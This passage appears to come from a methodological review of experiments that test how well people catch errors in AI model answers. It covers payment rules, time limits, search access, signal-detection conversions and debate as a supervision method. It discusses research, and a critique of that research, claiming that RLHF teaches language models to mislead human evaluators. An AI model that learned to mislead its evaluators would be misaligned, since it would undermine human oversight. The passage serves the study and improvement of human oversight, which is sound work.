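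A rule that seems simpler pays participants the probability they gave to whatever turned out to be true, but it is not proper because it rewards exaggeration. Someone who is 70% sure expects to earn 0.58 if she says 70% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) but 0.70 if she says 100%. The researcher would then find participants overconfident because of the payment rule.

The quadratic rule encourages honesty but hardly rewards reading when errors are rare. Suppose a participant states 95% confidence that each answer is correct, and 95% of the answers are. She scores 0.9975 on each correct answer and 0.0975 on each wrong one, for an average of about 0.95. A perfect judge would average 1. If half the answers were wrong, someone who always stated 50% would average 0.75, so reading could raise the average by about five times as much.

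### Paying more for catching errors

The designer can increase the reward for reading by deducting more for misses than for false alarms. In the next table, one of the 20 answers is again wrong. Each participant starts with a sum of money and loses one point for each false alarm and more for a miss. The reader has a d′ of 1 and uses the threshold that minimises her expected losses.

| Points lost for a miss | Expected loss if she accepts everything | Expected loss if she reads | Share of the loss that reading saves | Best catch rate | Best false alarm rate |
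|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 5 | 4.6 | 8% | 20% | 3% |
| 19 | 19 | 11.7 | 38% | 69% | 31% |

When misses and false alarms carry equal penalties, reading barely reduces the loss for someone whose suspicions are this unreliable. When the penalty for a miss is 19 times the penalty for a false alarm, reading reduces the loss by more than a third. But a heavier penalty for misses also lowers the best threshold for flagging an error, so two studies with different penalties can report very different catch rates for equally able participants. The designer should therefore state the penalties.

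Paying participants for their judgments of one wrong answer and one correct answer, each drawn at random after the experiment, has the same effect as the 19-point penalty. A participant who accepts every answer then earns only half of the maximum. This method doesn't suit experiments in which participants state the probability that an answer is correct. Half the answers that count for payment are wrong, so participants would earn most by stating probabilities that are too low for the full set, and the researcher would find them underconfident.

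Researchers also have to tell participants the payment rule and judge them by it. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, a traveller decides whether to book a flight that may be delayed. If she books, she gains 50 cents when the flight is punctual and loses $1 when it is delayed. If she doesn't book, she loses 50 cents when the flight is punctual and gains 80 cents when it is delayed. She does best by declining whenever the chance of a delay exceeds about 36%. If a researcher paid by this rule but counted only correct predictions, a traveller who declined at a 40% risk would look too cautious, even though declining was her best choice under the payment rule.

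Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's judgment. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants in at least one condition enough information to work out the best response. In an error-detection experiment, participants would need to know how misses and false alarms affect their pay, and roughly how common the errors are.

A comprehension question before the task can show whether participants understand the payment rule. One study in Kaur and colleagues' review asked such a question about its payment rule for stated risks. If the rule is quadratic, researchers should tell participants in the instructions that they will earn most on average by stating what they really believe, and give two or three examples. Few participants need the formula.

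In another study in the review, researchers told participants that at least the top half would receive a $2 bonus, then paid it to everyone. This treats participants equally but deceives them, and those who learn of such practices may stop believing what researchers say about pay.

### Matching the stakes to the setting

A large bonus can make an experiment less realistic. Someone who asks a chatbot for the plot of a film loses almost nothing if the answer is wrong, so paying participants several dollars to find the error would overstate how carefully people normally read. Flat pay can have the opposite effect, because a chatbot user wants the answer, whereas a crowd worker may only want to finish. A designer can instead give participants a reason to care about the answer itself. For instance, a model could describe the conditions of two gift cards, and each participant could keep the card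 she chose. If she believed a false claim about one of them, she might choose the card that was less useful to her.

Raters who produce training data have different incentives. Employers may pay them per item, check a sample of their work and stop hiring those who make too many mistakes. An experiment about raters should copy those conditions as closely as possible, because a rater who earns more by working faster has a reason to accept a plausible answer without checking it.

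For doctors or lawyers, a missed error can do far more harm than an unnecessary check. The designer can ask practitioners how many unnecessary checks they would accept to prevent one missed error, and use their answer to set the penalties. But a penalty of a few cents cannot reproduce the fear of harming a patient. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their results from low-stakes mazes may not apply where a wrong decision has serious consequences. Kaur and colleagues warn that money can motivate crowd workers more than the stakes of the decision. They also cite a study in which the amount at stake, within the limited range tested, had no effect on lay people's trust in a model.

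If the aim is to learn what people can detect when they try, a large bonus is appropriate, with base pay that covers the time careful reading takes. A second group on flat pay would show how much detection depends on willingness to try. If the flat-pay group catches 20% of errors and the bonus group 45%, with the same false alarm rate and the same unaided baseline, then many of the errors the flat-pay group missed were detectable with more effort. If both groups catch 20%, the designer should compare how long they spent on each answer. Similar times would suggest that the bonus was too small to change effort, whereas longer times in the bonus group would suggest that its participants tried harder but couldn't find more errors.

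## Setting time limits and access to outside sources

Even motivated participants need time to find errors, and often a source to check them against. Studies differ widely on both. Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle, while Recchia and colleagues asked participants to research each question online for about 20 minutes.

### How the catch rate grows with time

The simplest model treats checking as a search. If someone looks steadily for an error and never gets a better idea of where it is, the chance that she finds it within V minutes is

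1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the mean time it takes to find an error that is there. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, takes this curve from a 1946 US Navy report on search by Koopman and applies it to people who check an AI system's work.

If κ is 5 minutes, a participant finds 18% of errors in one minute, 63% in five minutes and 95% in fifteen. Two researchers could therefore test the same people on the same errors and report catch rates of 18% and 95%, just because one allowed one minute and the other allowed fifteen.

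The formula assumes that all errors take equally long to find on average. Suppose instead that half the errors are quick to find (κ = 2) and half are slow (κ = 20). The last column of the table shows what a researcher would predict if she fitted a single curve to the three-minute result.

| Time limit | Quick errors caught | Slow errors caught | All errors caught | Prediction from the three-minute result |
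|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 78% | 14% | 46% | 46% |
| 10 minutes | 99% | 39% | 69% | 87% |
| 30 minutes | nearly 100% | 78% | 89% | nearly 100% |

A researcher who extrapolates from short time limits would greatly overestimate how many errors participants find under longer ones, because participants first find the errors that take little time, and most of the remaining errors take longer. Some errors are also impossible for a given participant to find, however long she looks, so the share of errors found may level off well below 100% as the time limit increases.

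The curve describes only wrong answers. Extra time with a correct answer might help a participant settle a doubt or lead her to imagine an error, so the false alarm rate can fall or rise. The designer has to measure it at each time limit.

### How long a sensible participant would look

A time limit only sets a maximum, and participants may stop much earlier. Lijo works out how long a checker should look if she wants to lose as little time as possible overall. Suppose she believes that the answer is wrong with probability q. Finding an error costs R minutes of repairs, and missing it costs c minutes later on. After V minutes of checking, one more minute saves her about

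q × (1/κ) × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R)

minutes on average. She should stop when this saving falls to one minute, which gives

best checking time = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

If q is below q†, checking isn't worth her time. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so q† is about 0.85%. The best checking time grows with the logarithm of the believed error rate, so a tenfold increase in that rate adds about 11.5 minutes.

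| Believed share of wrong answers | Best checking time | Catch rate | Catch rate with a ten-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.4 minutes | 98% | 86% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 83% |

A ten-minute limit affects only the checker who expects half the answers to be wrong, and it shrinks the difference between the two checkers' catch rates from 15 points to 3. A researcher who used that limit to test whether people miss more errors when errors are rare could wrongly conclude that they hardly do.

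Lijo's paper is a single-author preprint, and its model leaves out false alarms. The logarithm also depends on the search curve being exponential. For any search curve, the model still implies the weaker result that someone who expects fewer errors never has reason to check longer.

Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers. A language model checked short financial briefs of nine figures each, and Lijo measured its effort by the number of figures it looked up. When 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure but the instructions put the rate at 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when it was told the true rate. Wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the finished briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. But when Lijo varied the stated error rate, the reviewer checked either everything or nothing in 96% of cases, whereas the formula predicts a gradual increase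 in checking. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm the logarithm even for AI reviewers, and it provides no direct evidence about people.

In one of the human studies that Lijo reanalyses, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task that GPT-4, now an old model, handled badly. Consultants without GPT-4 took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% were right. They may have trusted the model too much or felt that too little was at stake to justify more checking. Lijo notes that the published data can't separate these explanations.

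Lijo suggests dividing the time saved by the increase in errors. With GPT-4, the consultants saved 11.5 minutes and made 0.245 more errors per task, so using it was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. An error-detection experiment that compares two interfaces can report the same ratio if people work faster but miss more errors with one of them.

### Three minutes with a long passage

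Time limits also affect how to interpret the study by Wen and colleagues, described at the start, which compared two older models before and after RLHF. For the reading questions, the researchers recruited 35 evaluators through the freelancing site Upwork. Each evaluator saw a passage, a question, two answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Evaluators of programs had ten minutes and could write test cases and run the code. The evaluators were not told whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

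If the search curve holds, the rise in accepted wrong answers quoted earlier for one reading set-up would mean that the average time to find an error increased from about 3.4 to 7.0 minutes. The table shows the curve's predictions for longer time limits.

| Time limit | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes (observed) | 41% | 65% | 24 points |
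| 10 minutes (predicted) | 5% | 24% | 19 points |
| 20 minutes (predicted) | under 1% | 6% | 5 points |

These predictions are rough, because they treat every rejection as an error found and every error as equally hard. They still show that a large difference under a tight limit could nearly disappear with more time. If evaluators could never find the errors they missed under the tight limit, the difference would remain. A second group of evaluators with 20 minutes would have shown which was the case.

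Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have also criticized how the study trained its models. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reports major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very likely to reward tricks instead of good answers. When they fixed the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a forum version, *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, they concede that their evidence "is not comprehensive" because they repeated only part of the work.

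This criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It matters less for the evaluators' judgments, because people accepted those wrong answers within three minutes regardless of how the models came to write them. The acceptance rates still measure how hurried readers judged one unusual set of answers.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) studies legibility, or how easily people can check an answer. Contractors judged solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The paper reports a tension between a model's performance and the legibility of its solutions, and proposes a training method that makes solutions easier to follow. In terms of the search curve, this method is meant to lower κ, whereas the worry about RLHF is that it raises κ.

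Three minutes is more than enough time to redo a short sum, but too little to read a passage of several thousand words. Comparing catch rates from studies with a three-minute limit therefore makes little sense unless their materials take about the same time to read.

### A 30-second limit and answers that never arrived

Shaw and Nave's second study used the same reasoning puzzles and secretly manipulated assistant as their experiment on bonuses. Of 485 participants, 228 had a 30-second countdown on each puzzle and 257 had no limit. The limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the one puzzle each participant attempted without the assistant, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the puzzles where the assistant was available. Both groups consulted it about equally often, on roughly half of those puzzles.

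The next table covers the puzzles on which they consulted it. The values of d′ come from the pooled percentages.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers followed | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Wrong answers followed | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| False alarm rate | 19.7% | 32.6% |
| Catch rate | 25.4% | 27.7% |
| d′ | 0.19 | −0.14 |

Taken literally, the negative d′ means hurried participants rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones. Chance could explain this, since Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit changed how selectively people followed the assistant. The scoring may also have distorted the figures.

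Thirty seconds is a short time to read a puzzle, question a chatbot, read its reply and type an answer. Shaw and Nave counted puzzles that participants failed to answer in time as incorrect, but they don't report in their main text how many there were or how they treated them when calculating the rates in the table. A simple comparison with the assistant's answer would record a blank as a rejection, even if the participant was about to copy that answer.

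A second analysis in the same paper suggests that this matters. It sorts the cases in which participants consulted a wrong assistant by whether they followed it, corrected it, or departed from it but were still wrong. With the 30-second limit, participants corrected the assistant in 6.2% of cases and departed from it but were still wrong in 13.8%, which leaves 80.0% in which they followed it. The study's own results give 72.3%. For the group with a bonus and feedback in the third study, the two analyses nearly agree (57.9% and 57.7%), so the paper seems to classify some of the timed cases differently in the two analyses. Without a limit, participants followed wrong answers in 74.6% of cases, so the limit made them either slightly less likely to do so (72.3%) or clearly more likely (80.0%), depending on which figure is right.

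A hypothetical example shows how much the scoring of timeouts can change a result. Participants are shown 100 wrong and 100 correct answers and run out of time on 20 of each. They reject 32 of the 80 wrong answers they judge and 8 of the 80 correct ones.

| How the researcher scores a timeout | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 40% | 10% | 1.03 |
| As an acceptance | 32% | 8% | 0.94 |
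| As a rejection | 52% | 28% | 0.63 |
| As a mistake | 32% | 28% | 0.12 |

Scoring timeouts as mistakes makes sense when the researcher wants to know how often people reach the right answer by a deadline. It measures detection poorly, because it counts every timeout on a correct model answer as a false alarm.

Excluding participants who run out of time can also bias the results. Those who sense a problem may keep looking until the time limit, while those who suspect nothing accept the answer quickly. The researcher would then discard some of the people who were closest to catching the error.

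Avoiding timeouts is better than correcting for them. When the limit expires, the experiment can hide the model's answer and give the participant a few more seconds to choose "accept" or "reject". If she is talking to a chatbot, the clock should stop while the chatbot writes its reply, so that a slow connection doesn't use up her checking time. The paper should report any remaining timeouts separately for wrong and correct model answers.

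### Twenty minutes of online research

In Recchia and colleagues' second study, 106 freelancers researched two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban, as in the first study. For each question, they estimated how likely each option was, read a fixed answer from GPT-4, now a very old model, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes while recording their screens, and gave a final estimate. The instructions ruled out ChatGPT and similar systems. Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

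Participants' final answers were right on 74% of questions without the research questions and 73% with them. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done just as well by accepting every answer unread. After their research, participants were more confident in both the model's correct and wrong answers, though their confidence rose less for the wrong ones.

The search curve doesn't account for this because it is based on the assumption that checking can only reveal an error. A layperson who looks up a rule of evidence may find a page that seems to support the wrong option, especially if she searches for the model's own wording. Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

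Some increase in confidence would be reasonable without any research, though. The participants knew that the model was usually correct, so reading its answer gave them a reason to lean towards it. A researcher can see what the research added by comparing the final estimate with the one participants made after reading the answer but before going online. If she had only the first and last estimates, she would attribute to the research a change that the model's answer had caused.

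Ten other people did the same research without seeing the model's answers and were right 73% of the time on average, with a margin of error of about ±9 percentage points. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw the model's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores varied much less among the people who saw the model's answers, which is expected if most of them stayed close to those answers. Strong researchers may do worse when they start from a model's answer, but two high scores are not enough to establish that.

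Recchia and colleagues also changed the time rule partway through. In the first wave, 67 people had to use the full 20 minutes, checking minor claims in the model's answer if necessary. In the second, 39 people could stop once they had reached a conclusion or continue past 20 minutes, though few continued. People were slightly less accurate with the model's research questions than without them in the first wave (72% against 74%), and there was no clear difference in the second (75% against 74%). But people in the second wave could also earn $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the 48 questions, so the time rule, the money or chance could explain the change.

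A comparison with the researchers' first experiment also can't separate the effect of time from the effect of access to sources. Participants in that experiment spent a median of 7 minutes per question and had no outside sources. The second study gave participants more time and access to the web, but it also replaced the conversation with a fixed answer, and its participants were more committed. To separate time from access, a designer needs four groups: a short limit and a long one, each with and without sources.

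### Supplied search results and participants' own searches

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, compared two ways of giving people sources. Each of the 560 participants rated nine answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, which are all old models now. Three answers were genuine, three slightly false and three grossly false, as in the earlier experiment on warnings.

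One group saw only the questions and answers. A second also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for each question. A third had to run a search, starting from a pre-filled query they could edit, and upload a screenshot of the results. The table gives average accuracy ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | No search results | Supplied results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
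| Slightly false answers | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Grossly false answers | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Gap between genuine and slightly false | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

Both kinds of search results lowered ratings of false answers by about the same amount and did not lower ratings of genuine ones, so people became better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Only participants who ran their own search also rated genuine answers higher.

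Nahar and colleagues found that about 91% of the search results in both groups contained at least one correct answer, so better results can't explain why people's own searches helped more with genuine answers. They suggest that people distrust a system that supplies evidence for its own claims. But the group that searched also had to do more, and probably spent longer on each question. A fair comparison would require recording the time in all three groups, or asking people in the other two to spend as long on each question.

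Participants gave slightly false answers an average rating of about 3.4, above the middle of the scale, even though the correct answer was usually on the screen. Some may not have read the results closely, and others may have noticed the mistake but thought the answer mostly right. The averages don't separate these cases. A designer could ask participants to copy the source sentence that settled the question, which would show who had found it.

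Participants who searched for themselves were also the most confident in their ratings for all three kinds of answer. For slightly false answers, their confidence averaged 3.73, compared with 3.53 for people without search results, although chance could explain that difference. In Recchia and colleagues' study, research also made people more confident, but it didn't help them do better than the model. The two studies are compatible, since Nahar and colleagues used general questions that a quick search could answer, while Recchia and colleagues adapted their specialist questions so that nobody could find the answer by pasting the question into a search engine.

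Access to sources helps to the extent that people can find and understand the relevant page. Before the experiment, the designer should have a tester who doesn't know the answer key look up each question within the planned time limit. If the tester can't find the answer, participants effectively have no access to sources for that question. If the answer appears at the top of the first results page, the experiment mostly measures whether people bother to search.

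For that reason, it matters whether searching is compulsory. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study had to search for every answer, so the results don't show how much an optional search button would help. When searching is optional, the researcher should report the catch rate for all participants and the share of answers for which they searched. Comparing only those who searched with those who didn't would be misleading, because people search more when they are already suspicious.

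Participants may also consult another language model without meaning to, since search engines now often show an AI-written answer above the ordinary results. Forbidding chatbots doesn't prevent this. The designer can supply a fixed set of pages, or use screen recordings to find out what people read.

### Choosing a limit from a pilot

The time limit depends on the experiment's purpose. If the results should apply to raters who get three minutes per item, participants should also get three minutes. If the aim is to learn what people can detect at all, the limit should be longer than the time after which participants stop finding more errors, which is about three times κ on the simple search curve.

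If errors take an average of 5 minutes to find with one interface and 8 minutes with the other, an experiment comparing the two needs a time limit between 5 and 8 minutes.

| Time limit | First interface | Second interface | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 18% | 12% | 6 points |
| 6 minutes | 70% | 53% | 17 points |
| 15 minutes | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| 30 minutes | nearly 100% | 98% | 2 points |

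Hardly anyone finds the errors in one minute, and nearly everyone finds them in thirty, whichever interface they use. A six-minute limit is the most likely to reveal the difference between the interfaces.

To estimate κ, the designer can run a pilot without a limit, in which participants press a button as soon as they find an error and then point to it. She shouldn't simply average the times of those who succeed, because that leaves out everyone who gave up. If the exponential curve holds, the right estimate is

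κ = total time all participants spent looking / number of errors found

Suppose 40 people each check one wrong answer. Of these, 24 find the error after an average of 4 minutes, and 16 give up after an average of 6. Together they spend 192 minutes and find 24 errors, so κ is 8 minutes, twice the average among those who succeeded. This estimate assumes that the people who gave up would have had the same chance of finding the error in each additional minute. If they gave up because they had run out of places to look, 8 minutes is too low.

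The pilot should cover many different errors, and the designer should plot the share of errors participants find against time instead of relying on one value of κ. If the plot rises steeply and then flattens at 60%, more time won't help participants find the other 40%, but an outside source might.

In the main experiment, the software should record for each answer:

- how long the answer was on the screen before the verdict, and how much of that time the participant spent in another window;
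- when she opened a source, and which one;
- whether the limit expired before she gave a verdict.

Recorded decision times show whether the time limit mattered. If participants have ten minutes but typically decide within one, the catch rate reflects a minute or less of checking, and a longer limit would not change it. If many participants decide in the last few seconds, the limit probably cut their checking short. The researcher should report the median decision time separately for wrong and correct answers, and for each group.

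Logged times can also help identify careless participants, but some common rules work badly. Nahar and colleagues excluded 25 people whose completion times were more than three standard deviations from their group's average. Completion times usually have a long tail of slow participants, which makes the standard deviation large. If the average is 12 minutes and the standard deviation is 5, the lower cut-off is minus 3 minutes, so the rule can exclude only slow people, some of whom may have been the most careful.

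A minimum time based on reading speed is safer. At 250 words a minute, a 500-word answer takes two minutes to read, so a participant who finishes in 20 seconds can't have read it all. The designer can therefore set a minimum for each answer before she sees any results. If the experiment measures how people behave when nothing forces them to read, she should keep the fast participants in the main analysis, because accepting an answer unread is one way people miss errors.

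## Working out why published studies disagree

Published results on how well people notice a model's errors seem to conflict, though people of similar ability could have produced them all. Shaw and Nave's participants followed four out of five wrong answers, Nahar, Seo and colleagues' participants caught about half of the grossly false answers, and Steyvers and colleagues' readers could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. To find out whether studies really disagree, a reader can list the design choices behind each, convert the results to one scale, and then look for what causes any remaining difference.

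### Listing the design choices

The table covers the main studies described so far. The fifth column gives the conditions most likely to have affected each result.

| Study | Wrong answers | Share wrong | Questions | Pay, time and other conditions | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues, trivia | Natural | 37% | Trivia, with extra hard questions | 40 answers per person | AUC of 0.59 |
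| Kim and colleagues | Planted, by instruction | 50% | Yes/no facts that fewer than half of people know | Flat pay, no web searches | 77% of wrong answers accepted |
| Nahar, Seo and colleagues, no warning | Planted, by instruction | 67% | Common misconceptions | "Unsure" allowed | 25% of minor and 48% of major errors caught |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | Planted | About 50% | Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | Use of the assistant optional | 80% of wrong answers followed |
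| Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | Planted | About 50% | The same puzzles | Bonus and feedback for one group | 80% followed without them, 58% with them |
| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU | Natural | 43% | Four-choice exam questions | Free questioning of the model | 75% right with the model, which scored 66% at best alone |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Natural | 25% | Law, surgery and Lojban | Median of 7 minutes, no outside sources | 71% right with the model, which scored 75% alone |
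| Wen and colleagues, one reading set-up | Natural, from specially trained models | Varied | Long passages | 3 minutes | 41% of wrong answers accepted before RLHF, 65% after |

These studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can suggest why their results differ but can't prove it. The table still helps narrow down the possible reasons. People working with a model scored higher than the model alone in Bowman and colleagues' study, but lower in Recchia and colleagues'. Their unaided scores, corrected for guessing, suggest that Bowman's participants already knew about 43% of the answers and Recchia's about 10%, so Bowman's participants had much more knowledge to add.

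### Converting the results to one scale

The conversion needs a catch rate and a false alarm rate, which papers often report as accuracy when the questions are yes/no. For these questions, people's accuracy when the model is wrong is the catch rate, and their accuracy when the model is right is one minus the false alarm rate. With more than two options, accuracy when the model is wrong is lower than the catch rate, because some people reject the model's answer and then choose another wrong one.

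Overall team accuracy isn't enough to determine how well people detect a model's errors. Suppose a model is right on 75% of yes/no questions, and people who use it are right on 80%. They could have caught 35% of its errors with a false alarm rate of 5%, or 80% of its errors with a false alarm rate of 20%.

Shaw and Nave report both rates. In Study 1, participants who consulted the assistant rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its correct ones, so

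d′ = z(20.2%) − z(7.3%) = −0.83 + 1.45 = 0.62

AUC = Φ(0.62/√2) = 0.67

The next table applies the same steps to other published rates.

| Group | Wrong answers not rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | 80% | 7% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 80% | 12% | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3, bonus and feedback | 58% | 8% | 1.22 | 0.81 |
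| Kim and colleagues, all responses | 77% | 25% | −0.06 | 0.48 |
| Nahar, Seo and colleagues, minor errors | 75% | 9% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Nahar, Seo and colleagues, major errors | 52% | 9% | 1.32 | 0.82 |

People who accept 80% of wrong answers may therefore still discriminate between correct and wrong answers at least as well as participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study, where the AUC was 0.59. Over-reliance was about as common in Kim and colleagues' experiment as in Shaw and Nave's Study 1, but Kim and colleagues' participants rejected correct answers more than three times as often and showed no overall discrimination. Comparing only the over-reliance rates would hide this difference.

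### How far to trust a converted AUC

One pair of rates can't confirm the equal-variance assumption behind the formula, because many ROC curves pass through a single point. If we assume only that the curve bows outwards, the rates in Study 1 fit any AUC from 0.56 to 0.82. The range for Study 3 is 0.54 to 0.69 without the bonus and feedback and 0.67 to 0.91 with them. So the improvement in Study 3 is probably real, but the difference between Study 1 (0.67) and the Study 3 group without the bonus and feedback (0.59) may not be. Chance adds uncertainty even if the variances are equal and the judgments are independent. The 95% confidence intervals are then 0.61 to 0.72 for Study 1 and 0.53 to 0.64 for that Study 3 group.

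Pooling everyone's judgments can also change a study's estimate. In Shaw and Nave's mixed-effects analysis of Study 1, the odds of rejection were 4.19 times as high for wrong answers as for correct ones, while the pooled percentages give a ratio of 3.2. Dividing the logarithm of the 4.19 odds ratio by about 1.7 gives an approximate d′ of 0.84, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.72 instead of 0.67. For the unpaid group in Study 3, their analysis found no reliable difference between wrong and correct answers (p = 0.841), so that group's 0.59 may be no better than guessing.

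The rates also cover only puzzles on which people chose to consult the assistant. In Study 1, participants who trusted AI more consulted it more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers, so the rates over-represent them.

Running the same analysis on the individual judgments from each study would avoid some of these problems, but those data are hard to get. Collins (2025), in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, estimates that fewer than 10% of the papers he has read on how people work with AI make their data openly available. When he emailed researchers for data and materials, about a fifth replied within a day and sent them, but most never answered. These figures reflect his own experience rather than a systematic count, but most comparisons will still have to start from published percentages, so small differences between converted AUCs deserve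 little weight.

### Debates between two advisers

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides between them. One side always defends a wrong answer, so judging a debate is a form of error detection.

Two early studies found that debate did not help readers answer questions. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave readers one argument for each of two answers. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, added a round of counter-arguments.

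Michael and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) support that conclusion in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They also describe a study by Khan and colleagues (2024), in which debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges who couldn't see the source text.

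| | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Two-option questions about stories | Hard reading questions | Claims about little-known science and technology |
| Debate | Argument and counter-argument by people | Debates written by people | Three turns per side by Claude Opus 4.5, up to 100 words each |
| What judges could read | Arguments, quotations and the story | Arguments and short quotations | Arguments |
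| Comparison | Story and quotations without arguments | One adviser, wrong half the time | The judges' own answers before the debate |
| Right with debate | 72.2% | 84% | 57.6% |
| Right in the comparison | 74.8% | 74% | 41.3% |

Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help people who can already consult the text. Judges could read the story for up to five minutes per judgment, and the groups with and without arguments both saw the quotations the argument writers had picked out. The researchers kept only the better-performing half of 32 judges from a pilot. When they didn't abstain, judges were right 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

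Michael and colleagues' judges were right 84% of the time without reading the passage. The two studies used different questions and judges, so comparing 84% with 78% doesn't show which kind of debate works better. But both results would make sense if a debate can partly replace a text that the judge can't see, while adding little for a judge who can read it.

The choice of comparison also matters. In Michael and colleagues' study, the single adviser was told to defend a wrong answer half the time, so someone who blindly trusted it would be right half the time. Blindly trusting a model that got 90% of such questions right would beat the 84% accuracy achieved with debate. The study therefore shows that debate beats this kind of adviser, but not that it beats simply asking a good model.

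Judges of a debate also have an easier decision, because they only have to pick the answer that makes them less suspicious. A judge with one adviser has to decide how much suspicion justifies rejecting the answer. In the equal-variance theory, the best possible accuracy is Φ(d′/2) with one adviser who is wrong half the time, and Φ(d′/√2) with two advisers. An accuracy of 74% with one adviser implies a d′ of at least 1.29, and a judge with that d′ would be right at least 82% of the time after hearing both sides.

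Most of the gain from 74% to 84% could therefore come from hearing a case for each answer, even if the debaters' replies to each other added nothing. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the judge assesses each case separately, whereas a good rebuttal should change how she sees the other side. An experiment could measure how much the replies matter by adding a group of judges who read only the two opening cases and still can't see the passage.

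Carro and colleagues' experiment is newer but less decisive than its title suggests. Their judges scored 41.3% before the debate, below the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. If they had ignored the debate and guessed the second time, they would still have made almost nine points of their sixteen-point gain. In a separate group, judges who questioned a single adviser went from 51.25% to 48.75%. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, but the percentages imply only about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the other, so the margin of error for the difference is about ±15 points.

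Researchers have directly tested some possible reasons for the conflict. Parrish and colleagues compared judgments before and after the counter-arguments and found that this second turn made no detectable difference. Giving judges a stronger incentive to abstain when unsure did not make the arguments useful either. Michael and colleagues compared human debaters with less skilled AI debaters. With the humans, judges did better in debates but worse with a single adviser, so debating skill can change the size of debate's advantage over a single adviser.

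Access to the text is the most plausible explanation, but this is still a conjecture. Parrish and colleagues ran a pilot in which judges decided before and after opening the story, some with arguments and some without, but they used the pilot to select judges and set the time limit. Carro and colleagues report that Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate doesn't consistently beat direct answers when debaters have no information that the judge lacks. This supports the explanation, but the judges in that study were language models, and Carro and colleagues found that models and people can respond differently to the same debates. A direct test would be to show people the same debates and let a randomly chosen half read the text.

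### Explanations, sources and length

An explanation might expose a wrong answer or make it more persuasive. Si and colleagues (2023) ran a fact-checking study with 16 participants in each condition. According to Kim and colleagues, explanations in that study increased reliance even on wrong answers, but inconsistencies in the explanations could reduce that reliance. Kim and colleagues later found the same in a much larger experiment, which also tested links to sources. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) then reported in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* that people caught the most errors in responses of medium length.

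In the table, d′ and c come from the rates each paper gives for wrong and correct answers. Friedman and colleagues' rates are estimates from their statistical model.

| Response | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: answer only | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
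| Answer, explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Friedman and colleagues: short | 24.5% | 28.5% | −0.12 | 0.63 |
| Medium | 54.2% | 18.9% | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Long | 30.7% | 20.5% | 0.32 | 0.66 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the negative d′ values in their experiment to their choice of questions that most people got wrong. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the values themselves.

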